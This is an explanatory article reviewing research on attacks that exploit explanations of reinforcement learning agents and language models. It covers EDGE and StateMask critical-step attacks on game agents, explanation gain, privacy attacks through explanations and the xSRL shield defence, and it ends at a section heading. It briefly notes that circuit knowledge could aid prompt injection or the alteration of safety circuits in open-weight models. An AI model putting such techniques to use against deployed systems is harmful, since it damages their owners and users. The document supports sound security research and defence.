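# Attacks that use explanations of reinforcement learning agents and large language models

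## What explanations reveal and what an attacker can do with them

An explanation of an AI system gives reasons for something the system did. It may be a ranking of the inputs that most influenced a decision, a map of features inside a neural network, or a passage of written reasoning. Developers use explanations to find faults, auditors use them to check a system's conduct, and some laws require owners to provide them. An explanation-based attack uses the same information against the system. Someone who knows which inputs a model relies on, or when a mistake would harm its performance most, can choose what to target and when. Researchers have built such attacks against reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to act in an environment, and large language models, which generate text.

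Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" on explainable models in computer security, name three readers of an explanation: the user who acts on the model's output, the designer who builds the model, and the adversary. They observe that users and adversaries handle explanations in similar ways but with opposing intent. In their worked example, they trained a model to detect botnet traffic in a public set of network records. Standard explanation tools showed that it relied heavily on the time a connection began and the port it came from, but both patterns were accidents of the laboratory recording. When they moved the start time of one harmless connection back by four weeks, the model went from rating it 65% likely to be malicious to rating it 94% likely to be benign. As designers, Nadeem and colleagues responded by deleting the two fields and accepting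 a fall in balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 74.4% as the more realistic figure. An attacker trying to get hostile traffic through could use the same explanations to learn which fields the model relies on.

### Agents, policies and language models

In the video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down to return a ball. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent plays one side. At each time step it receives a state, here the picture on the screen (in practice the last few pictures, so that the ball's direction is visible). It then takes an action: up, down or stay. The game returns a reward of +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network does this job. Training looks for the policy with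 the highest expected total reward,

η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two more quantities help show where an agent is vulnerable. The state value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action a in that state. While the ball flies towards the opponent, up, down and stay have almost the same Q value. When the ball is about to pass the agent's paddle, only one action saves the point, so the Q values spread apart.

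A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) notes that this can also be treated as a series of decisions: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is a score for the finished reply, often based on human preferences. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The company that runs the model decides whether users see all of the trace, a summary, or nothing.

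### Kinds of explanation

In their survey, Cheng, Yu and Xing sort methods for explaining agents by what each method singles out. Feature-level methods identify parts of the agent's observation, state-level methods identify moments in an episode, and dataset-level methods identify items in the training data. Model-level methods make the policy itself readable. A language model's written reasoning does not obviously fit any of the four categories, although Cheng, Yu and Xing hope for explanations in plain narrative.

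Feature importance is a score for how much each part of an input influenced one decision. Drawn over an image, these scores form a saliency map, which for a Pong agent should highlight the ball and the paddles. The simplest score is the gradient, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write as g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x) in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. It measures how fast the model's output f(x) changes as each part of the input x changes. Other methods alter a patch of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes.

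Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide credit for a model's output among its features. Suppose a spam filter scores an email 0.1 if it contains neither of two suspicious words, 0.3 if it contains only "free", 0.2 if it contains only "prize" and 0.9 if it contains both. Adding "free" first raises the score by 0.2, while adding it second raises the score by 0.7. The Shapley value of "free" is the average of these increases, 0.45. The same calculation gives "prize" 0.35, and the two values add up to the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9. However, a Shapley value is a poor forecast of what happens when someone edits the email. If a spammer deletes "free" from an email containing both words, the score falls by 0.7. The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of features, so tools such as SHAP estimate the averages.

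A critical time step is a moment when the agent's action strongly affects the final reward. In a Pong rally of a hundred steps, the critical ones might be the handful before the ball reaches the paddle. Some methods, such as EDGE, learn from recorded episodes which states are associated with winning. Others, such as StateMask, replace the agent's actions with random ones during play and identify the non-critical steps, where this does not lower the reward. As Cheng and colleagues note, methods that learn from recorded episodes depend on those recordings, and they reveal little about states that the recordings lack.

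Explanations can also trace a model's output to its training data. Influence functions estimate how the model's parameters would change if one training example were given more weight or removed, and these estimates can be used to rank examples by their influence on an output. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a museum, an outdated web page might rank first. The technique has worked badly on large language models so far. Cheng and colleagues relay three suspected causes: approximation errors at that scale, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that parameters can change without changing the model's behaviour.

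An explanation at the level of the model itself may be a policy short enough to read, such as a decision tree with the branch "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". Nobody can read a large network this way, so researchers look for structure inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found that single neurons in text models tracked things like quotation marks and brackets. By mid-2024, they could extract such internal features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of features whose connections carry out some computation.

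Written reasoning is the kind of explanation most people see. A model asked for 17 × 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. These steps are correct, but that alone does not show that the network used them to reach 408.

Researchers have not settled on one way to classify explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and groups them by what the explanation covers: the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of play, or a single action. For an attacker, an explanation of one action suggests which part of the input to tamper with, an explanation of a sequence suggests when to do so, and an explanation of the policy may expose a weakness that recurs in every game.

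### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what actually drives the model's behaviour. An attacker needs it as much as an auditor does, and neither can assume it. For one connection that Nadeem and colleagues' botnet detector had wrongly flagged, SHAP gave its largest weight, 0.23, to a field that records the connection's state. LIME, which fits a simple model to inputs near the one being explained, gave the same field 0.01 and ranked it near the bottom. Across 140 connections, the two tools had a disagreement rate of 25.5% on their top three features. They compute importance differently, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong, but an attacker who followed the less faithful list would waste effort.

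Cheng and colleagues describe the usual fidelity test for explanations of agents. The experimenter disturbs the features or time steps that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the agent's reward falls, then disturbs those it ranks lowest and checks that the reward barely moves. For the same number of disturbed steps, a larger fall in the first case means higher fidelity. The first half of the test is effectively an attack, so the fidelity score and the damage from an attack come from nearly the same measurement. This makes it less surprising that better explanations guide more damaging attacks on agents, which Cheng and colleagues call a paradox.

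### Attacks with explanations and attacks on them

The security literature contains two lines of work that are easy to confuse. One studies attacks on the explanation itself. Let f be the model, g the explanation method and x an input. The attacker looks for a slightly altered input x′ such that f(x′) ≈ f(x) while g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x). Baniecki and Biecek, who review over 50 papers on such manipulation, illustrate it with a photograph that a classifier labels "dog" both before and after an invisible change, while the highlighted region shifts drastically. This harms whoever relies on the highlighting. In an example from *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of the security of explainable AI by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, the diagnosis from a CT scan stays the same but the highlighted area moves, so a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. Most of these attacks assume knowledge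 of the model's weights and the explanation method, though *eXIAA* (2025) proposes one that doesn't need this knowledge.

In an explanation-based attack, the attacker uses a model's explanations to change its behaviour or extract its secrets. For example, an attacker can fool an image classifier with fewer changes by altering only the pixels that a saliency map marks as important. The formal definition that Pachl and colleagues use for such attacks on predictions also requires the explanation to stay similar when the prediction changes. An attacker needs this similarity only if someone is using the explanations as a check. A Pong agent that misses the ball, for instance, loses the point regardless of how its saliency map looks afterwards.

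If a defender uses explanations to detect tampering, an attacker may use one explanation to find the system's weak point and then forge another to hide the tampering.

### Access, and who holds the explanation

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like an ordinary customer of a closed commercial service.

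Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue in *SoK*, a systematisation of privacy attacks, that this division is too coarse for attacks that involve explanations. A service can keep its weights secret but return the gradient with each prediction, which makes the model far easier to copy than if the service returned only a label. Papers have labelled both kinds of service "black-box". Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers instead state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, what the predictions contain, how the attacker obtains the explanation, what background data the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker can make and adapt.

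The fourth item matters most in practice, and they find five ways an attacker can get an explanation. A service may return the explanation with its answer. The attacker may compute one, either from the model's predictions or from a stand-in model trained to imitate the original. A report written for someone else, such as a bank customer, may leak. An insider may have explanations from training or debugging. The owner may have released a simplified, readable version of the whole model.

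An owner can withhold its published explanations or make them less precise. It can also secure customers' reports and restrict insiders' access, but it cannot recall a simplified model once people have downloaded it. Withholding explanations does not stop an attacker who can compute them, and Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks that keep part of their advantage even when the service offers no explanations. With open weights, an attacker can produce saliency maps, internal features and a full reasoning trace on a private machine. The only explanations the attacker cannot produce are those that need training data the owner has kept secret.

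The same limit applies to research on the internals of language models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing the circuit behind a single prompt. The paper states that the method enables no new attack on closed models because it requires the weights, but warns that someone might locate and alter safety-relevant circuits in open-weight models. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, predicts that knowledge of circuits will help attackers aim prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads) and will also help defenders. Both passages describe possibilities and give no measurements.

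### Explanation gain

That an attack used an explanation and succeeded does not establish that the explanation did much. The quantity of interest is the explanation gain: the attack's success with the explanation, minus its success with the same access but without it. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q),

where M is the measure of success, A the attack, o the model's ordinary output, e the explanation, K the attacker's background knowledge and Q the number of queries allowed. Everything except e must stay fixed.

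In a hypothetical example, a Pong agent loses 10% of its games. An attacker can force it to make a random move at 30 moments in each game, and an explanation ranks the moments by importance.

| How the attacker picks the 30 moments (invented numbers) | Games the agent loses |
|---|---|
| No attack | 10% |
| At random | 30% |
| When the ball is close to the agent's paddle | 68% |
| By the explanation's ranking | 75% |

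Using the explanation raises losses by 7 percentage points over timing the attack by the ball. This is the relevant comparison because anyone who can watch the screen can time the attack by the ball, so that rule belongs to "the same access". The difference is 45 points against random timing, and reporting only the first and last rows would make the explanation appear responsible for a 65-point increase. The attack is equally dangerous whichever comparison is used, but the smaller gain weakens the case for hiding the explanation, since doing so would prevent very few defeats.

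Comparing success rates can also hide a gain. If two attacks both succeed 90% of the time, but one needs 200 queries and the other needs 2,000, the comparison shows no difference. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes privacy attacks that use explanations in place of a model's other outputs. If the service already returns those outputs, using explanations instead may add nothing. A white-box attacker already has the model's weights, and an explanation computed from them contains no additional information, so it can only save the attacker effort.

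Published experiments often don't isolate how much explanations help an attacker, because the new attack also uses a better search method or more queries. Oksuz and colleagues single out an attack by Liu and others that guesses whether an image was in a classifier's training set. It hides the regions that an explanation ranks high or low and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. It scored between roughly 0.915 and 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a variant that cut the image into segments and used no explanation also improved substantially on older attacks, so much of the improvement comes from repeated probing. Yan and others made a cleaner comparison by training copies of image classifiers on predictions alone and on predictions plus feature importance. The benefit of explanations depended heavily on the task. They raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25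 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### What the surveys have covered

Pachl and colleagues reviewed over 70 publications, reflecting what they knew as of March 2024, and grouped the attacks by type of data and type of explanation. They distinguished attacks on explanations from attacks that use explanations to cause wrong predictions or to breach privacy by copying a model, reconstructing its inputs or detecting who was in its training data. Most of the work was on classifiers of images and tables. Of the sixteen works they cited on using explanations to cause wrong predictions, ten dealt with images, three with graphs, two with text and one with tables. In their conclusion, they listed reinforcement learning agents and large language models among the systems whose explanations still needed security research.

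For agents, part of that gap was in the survey's coverage, since its tables have no row for them even though research on such attacks had begun. The 2025 survey by Cheng, Yu and Xing lists explanation-based attacks on agents from 2020, 2021 and 2023, and Nadeem and colleagues had already described a game-playing program that used saliency maps to confuse its opponent. The 2025 survey places the attacks on agents at the feature level and the state level. It also lists one at the dataset level, where the attacker poisons the human-feedback data that trains a language model, and reports none at the model level.

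Saulières broadens the coverage of methods for explaining agents, with papers up to 2024, but does not set out to catalogue attacks. On language models, Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Oksuz and colleagues' survey is the narrowest of the recent ones and the strictest about evidence. They searched up to 2 August 2026 and included 25 studies in which a privacy attack actually used an explanation: 13 on copying models, nine on detecting training data and four on reconstructing private inputs, with one study counted twice. Most of the work still involves tables and images, and the survey describes mature attacks through the explanations of text and language-model services as sparse.

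## Forcing mistakes at an agent's critical time steps

An attacker who can disturb a Pong agent only a few times in each rally must save them for the moments when the ball is about to arrive. EDGE and StateMask both rank the moments of a game by their effect on the result, and both papers used these rankings to make agents lose. An older attack chose when to disturb the agent without any explanation method, which makes it a useful comparison.

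### Timing an attack without an explanation method

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically-timed attack. At each step the attacker computes

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s),

the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. If a Pong agent gives "up" a probability of 95% and "down" 1%, the gap is 0.94, and something is probably at stake. If it gives every action about the same probability, the gap is near zero and any move will do. The attacker strikes only when c(s) reaches a threshold β, and a higher β means fewer strikes. Some agents output Q values instead of probabilities, so for these Lin and colleagues first converted the Q values into probabilities. The strike itself was a tiny change to the picture the agent saw, computed to make it switch to its least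 preferred action.

They tried this on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. They did not report results for attacking a random 25%, so the experiment can't show whether the timing mattered or whether any 25% of the steps would have been enough.

The gap c(s) could also count as an explanation, since it ranks time steps by how much they seem to matter to the agent. It serves here as the case without an explanation because computing it takes one subtraction on numbers the agent already outputs.

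### How EDGE ranks the steps of a game

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) ranks steps without seeing the agent's network or its action probabilities. It needs only recordings of the states, the agent's actions and the final reward, but it needs many of them. It used 21,500 training episodes for Pong and over 31,000 for each of two games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. In Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.

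From these recordings EDGE learns to predict who wins. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns each step into a short list of numbers and summarises the whole episode in another. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, then converts these into one value per step. EDGE's version adds up two kinds of similarity, one between individual steps and one between whole episodes. The final stage is a weighted sum,

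y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise,

where y is the final reward, fₜ is the value for step t and wₜ is its weight. (When the result is just a win or a loss, the model turns such sums into probabilities.) Guo and colleagues kept this stage simple on purpose, so that anyone can read the importance of step t from its weight.

The weights are the same for every episode. If step 40 has a large weight, it counts as critical in every game, whatever is happening then. Guo and colleagues also built a version that computes new weights for each episode, but it had slightly lower fidelity and they did not use it in the attack. Fixed weights should work best in games where similar events happen at about the same step each time.

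### How StateMask ranks them

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures a step's importance more directly. It trains a second network, the mask, to replace the agent's actions with random ones without changing how well the agent does. At each step the mask takes the state as input and outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to replace it with a different action chosen at random. The mask should therefore learn to leave the critical steps alone, and the probability that it leaves a step alone is that step's importance.

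With π̄ for the original agent's policy and π for the policy of the agent with the mask in place, the objective is

minimise | η(π) − η(π̄) |,

where η is expected total reward, as before. Take an invented Pong agent with an expected reward of 0.9. One mask randomises the 60 steps when the ball is moving away, and the reward stays at 0.9. Another also randomises the last five steps before the ball arrives, and the reward falls to 0.3. The objective prefers the first mask, with a difference of 0 against 0.6.

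But a mask that never interferes also scores a perfect 0, and it doesn't show which steps matter. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a sparsity condition, which requires the mask to randomise at least a certain share of steps on average. In training, this condition becomes a bonus for interfering, weighted by w. Oddly, their settings list w as zero for five of the ten games they tested, including You-Shall-Not-Pass and StarCraft II, so nothing in the objective for those games steered training away from a mask that never interferes. They report, however, that changing w made little difference to fidelity in the two games where they varied it.

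The masks kept the reward close to the original, changing it by 5.17% on average across the ten games and by 14.98% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that if random actions help the agent at one step and hurt it at another, the two effects can cancel, and the mask may mark both steps as unimportant.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, simplified the method. If random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, masking can only lower the reward, so the method no longer needs an absolute difference. The mask can instead maximise the masked agent's reward plus a bonus each time it masks an action.

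StateMask does not need the agent's weights, but it needs an environment where someone can repeatedly override the agent's actions. Training took 20,000 steps for Pong, 20 million for You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million for StarCraft II. This training effectively tries out the attack in advance, because it finds by trial and error where random actions do harm. An attacker with the same access could run such a search without treating the result as an explanation.

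### What EDGE added to an attack

To turn EDGE's ranking into an attack, Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 episodes that the agent had won and picked the 30 steps most often ranked as critical. They then ran the agent in 500 test games and forced a random action at each of those steps. They repeated the experiment three times, and did the same with four other explainers that also predict an episode's result from recordings but derive the importance of each step differently.

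In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65.47 percentage points with EDGE and by 19.93 to 30.33 points with the other methods. EDGE's lead was much smaller in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the win rate fell by 35.13 points with EDGE and by 29.33 to 33.93 with the others, and the spread between runs was up to 5.77 points. In Kick-And-Defend, it fell by 43.47 points with EDGE and 41.20 with the next best method. The *EDGE* supplement reports significance tests based on three runs each. At the 0.05 level, EDGE's results differed significantly from those of only one of the four other methods in You-Shall-Not-Pass and two in Kick-And-Defend.

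The Pong result is much more solid. Forcing only ten steps chosen by EDGE still reduced the agent's performance by 61.87 points, and no other explainer caused a drop of more than 13.20. But at least one of the others was weak, because it applied a saliency method to a network that, according to the supplement, could not recognise losing Pong episodes at all. Its ranking nevertheless produced the second-largest drop at 30 steps, 30.33 points. That ranking may be little better than guesswork, so perhaps forcing 30 random moves at almost any time would cause a drop of about 30 points.

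The supplement also has the comparison most relevant to explanation gain. Guo and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' rule for choosing when to attack, but forced random actions at those moments instead of altering the picture. Both attacks therefore forced random actions, but at different times.

| Forced steps in Pong | Fall in win rate, preference gap | Fall in win rate, EDGE | EDGE's advantage |
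|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.34 | 61.87 | 11.53 |
| 20 | 61.33 | 64.00 | 2.67 |
| 30 | 62.33 | 65.47 | 3.14 |

With 30 steps, EDGE's advantage is about three points, which is not statistically significant in the supplement's test (p = 0.17). With ten steps, the advantage is larger and just reaches significance (p = 0.04). So EDGE helped when the attacker could target only a few steps, but hardly at all when the attacker could target enough to cover most of the critical ones without it.

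This comparison assumes an attacker who can read the agent's action probabilities. An attacker who can only watch the agent play cannot compute the preference gap, so EDGE may be more useful to them than the table suggests. A fair comparison in that case would be between EDGE and a rule of thumb such as striking when the ball is close, which Guo and colleagues did not test. They also could not run the preference rule on the two MuJoCo agents, whose networks output actions directly without probabilities, so those games have no comparison with an attack that doesn't use an explainer.

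### What StateMask added

Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of attack but forced a fixed 10%, 20% or 30% of steps. They compared StateMask with EDGE and with two rankings that use the agent's value estimates. Value-max ranks a step by its state value V(s). LazyMDP ranks it by how far the best action's Q value exceeds the average over actions, which is similar to the preference gap. Each cell below gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, at 10%, 20% and 30%. CartPole and Pendulum have no winner, so their figures are changes in reward.

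| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 / −65.7 / −71.1 | −0.4 / −7.1 / −70.1 | −36.2 / −57.0 / −62.6 | −84.9 / −85.5 / −86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 / −6.9 / −11.7 | −14.8 / −55.1 / −61.9 | −28.9 / −50.6 / −61.9 | −35.9 / −61.7 / −61.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.5 / −28.5 / −37.3 | −24.6 / −64.2 / −74.3 | −28.3 / −60.4 / −73.6 | −28.4 / −68.6 / −74.1 |
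| StarCraft II | −70.0 / −93.3 / −97.0 | −77.3 / −93.0 / −97.0 | −72.0 / −93.0 / −97.0 | −83.0 / −94.0 / −97.0 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 / −56.7 / −76.2 | −26.3 / −67.6 / −82.7 | −22.6 / −53.8 / −69.8 | −35.4 / −71.9 / −85.5 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.3 / −6.7 / −19.5 | −8.1 / −18.2 / −25.1 | −4.4 / −7.6 / −13.9 | −17.2 / −29.9 / −42.9 |
| Breakthrough | −6.5 / −13.7 / −26.3 | −18.0 / −30.9 / −42.7 | −18.9 / −26.9 / −36.0 | −88.7 / −95.9 / −98.3 |
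| DouDizhu | −0.3 / −10.5 / −11.3 | −18.6 / −24.4 / −28.1 | −25.2 / −32.3 / −32.7 | −29.9 / −32.9 / −34.5 |
| CartPole (reward) | −79.0 / −153.2 / −237.0 | −4.9 / −21.0 / −73.0 | −0.5 / −13.9 / −56.7 | −127.8 / −198.1 / −332.1 |
| Pendulum (reward) | −58.8 / −129.4 / −201.4 | −255.8 / −432.2 / −563.6 | −135.2 / −241.2 / −372.9 | −570.8 / −707.7 / −796.1 |

At 10% and 20%, StateMask did the most damage in all ten games. In Pong, the agent's share of rallies won fell from about 91% to roughly 6%. The gap between StateMask and the other rankings was widest in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race a piece to the far side. At 10%, StateMask did 88.7 points of damage there, and no other ranking reached 19.

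Elsewhere StateMask's lead is small. In Kick-And-Defend, with 10% of the steps attacked, it beat LazyMDP by 0.04 of a point. In Connect 4 it beat EDGE by two points, with a spread of three. With random orders at 30% of the steps, the StarCraft II agent lost exactly 97 points under all four rankings, presumably because it had no more games to lose.

In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE did far worse in StateMask's experiments than in its own paper. Guo and colleagues had reported a fall of 35.13 points with 30 forced steps, in episodes padded to 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues got a fall of 11.7 from EDGE with 30% of the steps forced. In Pong the two papers roughly agree. The papers count steps differently and may have used different versions of the agents, so the gap doesn't clearly show a failure to replicate. Fixed step numbers may also transfer badly to games whose timing varies. Three of EDGE's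 four authors also worked on StateMask, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the weaker figure.

### No attack at random steps

Neither paper reports, even in its supplement, a control that forces the same number of random actions at randomly chosen steps. The falls in win rate therefore don't show how much the explanations helped the attacks. A fall of 35 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass might be almost entirely due to forcing random actions at all, or mostly due to when they were forced.

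Comparison with weaker explainers can't replace this control, because an explainer's ranking can be worse than random. This is probably true of Value-max in Pong, where forcing random moves at the 10% of steps it selected lowered the agent's performance by 0.4 points. A state has high value when the agent is likely to win, perhaps because it has just hit a shot the opponent can't reach, so its next move hardly matters. Value-max may therefore select the safest moments to interfere. StateMask appears to add over 84 points when compared with Value-max, but 49 when compared with LazyMDP and 22 when compared with EDGE.

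Still, timing clearly matters in Pong and Breakthrough, where forcing the same share of random actions had very different effects depending on the ranking used to choose the time steps. Timing seems to matter much less in StarCraft II. In the one direct comparison with a simple timing rule, in Pong, EDGE had a modest advantage that shrank as the attacker got more strikes.

The researchers evidently knew about this kind of control, because they used it when retraining agents. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues report that agents improved more when retrained from critical states than from states picked by a random explanation. The attack papers also needed a comparison with a random explanation.

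### Do more faithful explanations make stronger attacks?

A 2025 survey by Cheng, Yu and Xing, who all worked on StateMask, linked better explanations to more damaging attacks. Two studies appear to support this link. Guo and colleagues found that EDGE's explanations had the highest fidelity in every game they tested, and that attacks using them usually did the most damage. Cheng and colleagues found the same for StateMask.

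But the fidelity test is itself close to an attack. Both teams take the steps an explainer ranks highest, find the longest unbroken run among them, replay the game up to that point, force random actions throughout the run and then let the agent finish. In the form used for StateMask, the score is

fidelity = log(p_d) − log(p_l),

where p_d is the change in reward as a fraction of the largest possible change, and p_l is the length of the run as a fraction of the episode. If random actions over 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.05), about 2.3. If it takes 20% of the episode to do that, the score is about 0.9. The score is in effect the damage per forced step, on a logarithmic scale.

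Guo and colleagues point out that the fidelity test replays episodes the explainer has already seen, while the attack applies the ranking to new ones. The attack therefore tests whether an explanation carries over from one game to the next. But it doesn't show that understanding an agent better, in some independent sense, makes it easier to defeat.

The explainer with the best fidelity did not always produce the most damaging attack. With ten forced steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE had the best fidelity, but the agent lost 9.60 points, slightly less than the 9.73 it lost with a rival explainer called Rudder. The *EDGE* supplement also measures how well each explainer accounts for its own prediction model, and reports that explainers that did well on this sometimes had poor fidelity to the agent.

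An independent test would need critical moments known from some other source. Small games such as Tic-Tac-Toe can provide them, because a computer can work out every possible continuation and list the positions where one wrong move loses the game. Cheng and colleagues made a similar check for a single Connect 4 game, in which StateMask marked the opening move as important. This is consistent with the game theory result that starting in the centre column is an advantage. They did not check the rankings this way across many games.

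### Who could replace an agent's actions?

Guo and colleagues call altering what the agent sees physically unrealistic, and present forced actions as an alternative. But replacing an action isn't easy either, because the attacker has to get between the policy and whatever it controls, for example by breaking into the link that carries commands to a robot's motors. An attacker with that access has little need for random actions, since they could send the worst command available or take over control.

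Timing matters when the attacker can interfere only occasionally, either because the connection allows no more or because constant interference would reveal the attack. Lin and colleagues had the second reason in mind. The EDGE and StateMask experiments include nothing that tries to detect the attack, so they don't measure how much the rankings help an attacker avoid detection.

The attacker also has to obtain the ranking. EDGE needs thousands of recorded games. Such recordings may be easy to get for an agent that plays in public but hard for one that runs a factory. StateMask requires a copy of the agent in a simulator, or permission to make the real one misbehave for thousands or millions of steps. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that random actions may be unacceptable in safety-critical settings and suggest using a simulator instead, which the developer is much more likely to have than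 an outsider.

For these reasons, the experiments work better as stress tests than as forecasts of real attacks. A random action at the wrong moment resembles a brief hardware fault, and an operator would want to know that a few such faults can make an agent lose most of its games. The *EDGE* supplement suggests a more practical attack, which would alter the agent's observations only at the steps the explanation marks as critical, but Guo and colleagues left it for future work. An opponent in the same game doesn't need to tamper with the agent's actions or observations, since it can disrupt the agent by the way it plays.

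### Using the same rankings to defend agents

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE against that kind of opponent. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a blocker trained to exploit the runner learned to fall to the ground on purpose, and the runner often fell over too. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps where the blocker was doing this, and it gave those steps less weight in games the runner won.

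They concluded that the runner would do better if it ignored the blocker. When they hid the blocker from the runner's observations at the critical steps, its win rate rose by 35.30 points. Using the other explainers' rankings to choose the steps gave gains of 8.54 to 25.42 points, and here EDGE's lead over each of them is statistically significant. The experiment covers only one opponent in one game, and they didn't test hiding the blocker at every step, which would need no explanation.

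Repairing an agent's ordinary mistakes was harder. Guo and colleagues took games the agent had lost and replayed each one ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored its states and actions in a table, which the patched agent followed if it met one of those states again. This raised win rates by 2.75 points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. More replays did not reliably help. In Pong the gain rose to 4.84 points with 20 replays per game but fell to 0.80 with 30, because an action that wins one game can lose another that the agent would have won.

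Cheng and colleagues instead resumed training from the critical states. Agents that were already strong gained between 0.47 and 2.47 points in the games with a winner. Half-trained agents gained far more, including 69.00 points in Breakthrough, but the other three rankings produced gains of 65.80 to 68.80 there, so most of that improvement evidently came from the extra training. *RICE* warns that an agent which restarts only from critical states can overfit to them, and mixes in ordinary starting positions to prevent this. Improving an agent also doesn't always make it safer, since one of the tasks in *RICE* is mutating malware.

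An attacker using these rankings could take dozens of points from a strong agent, while a defender using them usually recovered two or three. This is partly because a strong agent has few losses to repair, and partly because a bad move is much easier to find at a critical moment than a good one. Neither paper shows whether a patched agent would withstand the attack, because both tested their patches only in normal play.

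### Attacking an agent and then patching it

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) did run the attack again after the patch. To explain the agent's behavior, they estimate two numbers for each state and action: Q_task, the reward the agent can expect, and Q_risk, the expected future cost of breaking safety rules. They group similar states and draw the policy as a graph, with the groups as points, the actions as arrows and the two estimates written beside each group.

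In the main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers recorded 500 episodes and used the graph to find states where Q_risk exceeded a threshold. They then ran another 500 episodes in which a separate hostile policy chose the agent's actions at some of those states. When the hostile policy chose the actions at half of those states, the agent's safety, measured as the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely, fell by about 72%.

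The attack used the explanation to choose which states to target, but a policy trained to cause accidents chose the actions, and that policy surely accounts for some of the attack's success. The main experiments don't include the same hostile actions at randomly chosen states, so the gain from the graph is again unknown. The graph also wasn't especially accurate. For the agent before the attack, it predicted the right action 63.4% of the time, and its risk estimates had a normalised error of 44.5%. If the graph did help, the attack needed only a rough estimate of which states were dangerous.

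The patch uses the same risk estimate, Q_risk. A shield checks each action and replaces it with one from a separate safety policy when Q_risk is above a limit. The original agent needs no retraining. Shefin and colleagues tried three safety methods, and the best kept the agent almost as safe under attack as it was when not attacked.

This result is encouraging, but the test favours the defence because the attack targets states with high estimated risk, which are the ones the shield guards. An attacker who knew about the shield would look for dangerous states that Q_risk underestimates, and with errors of this size there may be many. The shield must also act after the attacker does, because someone who controls the final command to the motors can override the safety policy as easily as the original one.

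Shefin and colleagues then asked 270 people which of two agents was safer, the patched or the unpatched one, with 30 people for each combination of three explanations and three safety methods. The explanation was either the two estimates at particular moments, a graph without the estimates, or both together. Averaged over the safety methods, 70% of the people who saw only the estimates chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw only the graph and 81% of those who saw both. The graph seems to have helped more than the estimates did. But the participants had also watched videos in which the agent failed under attack without a patch and succeeded with one, so they could have picked the safer agent without using the explanation.

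## Training an opponent and altering observations with feature importance

An opponent can make a strong agent lose by moving strangely in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this attack without using an explanation of the agent. A later team added an explanation and tested the attack with and without it, so their experiments give a fairly clean estimate of how much the explanation improves the attack.

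### Winning by falling over

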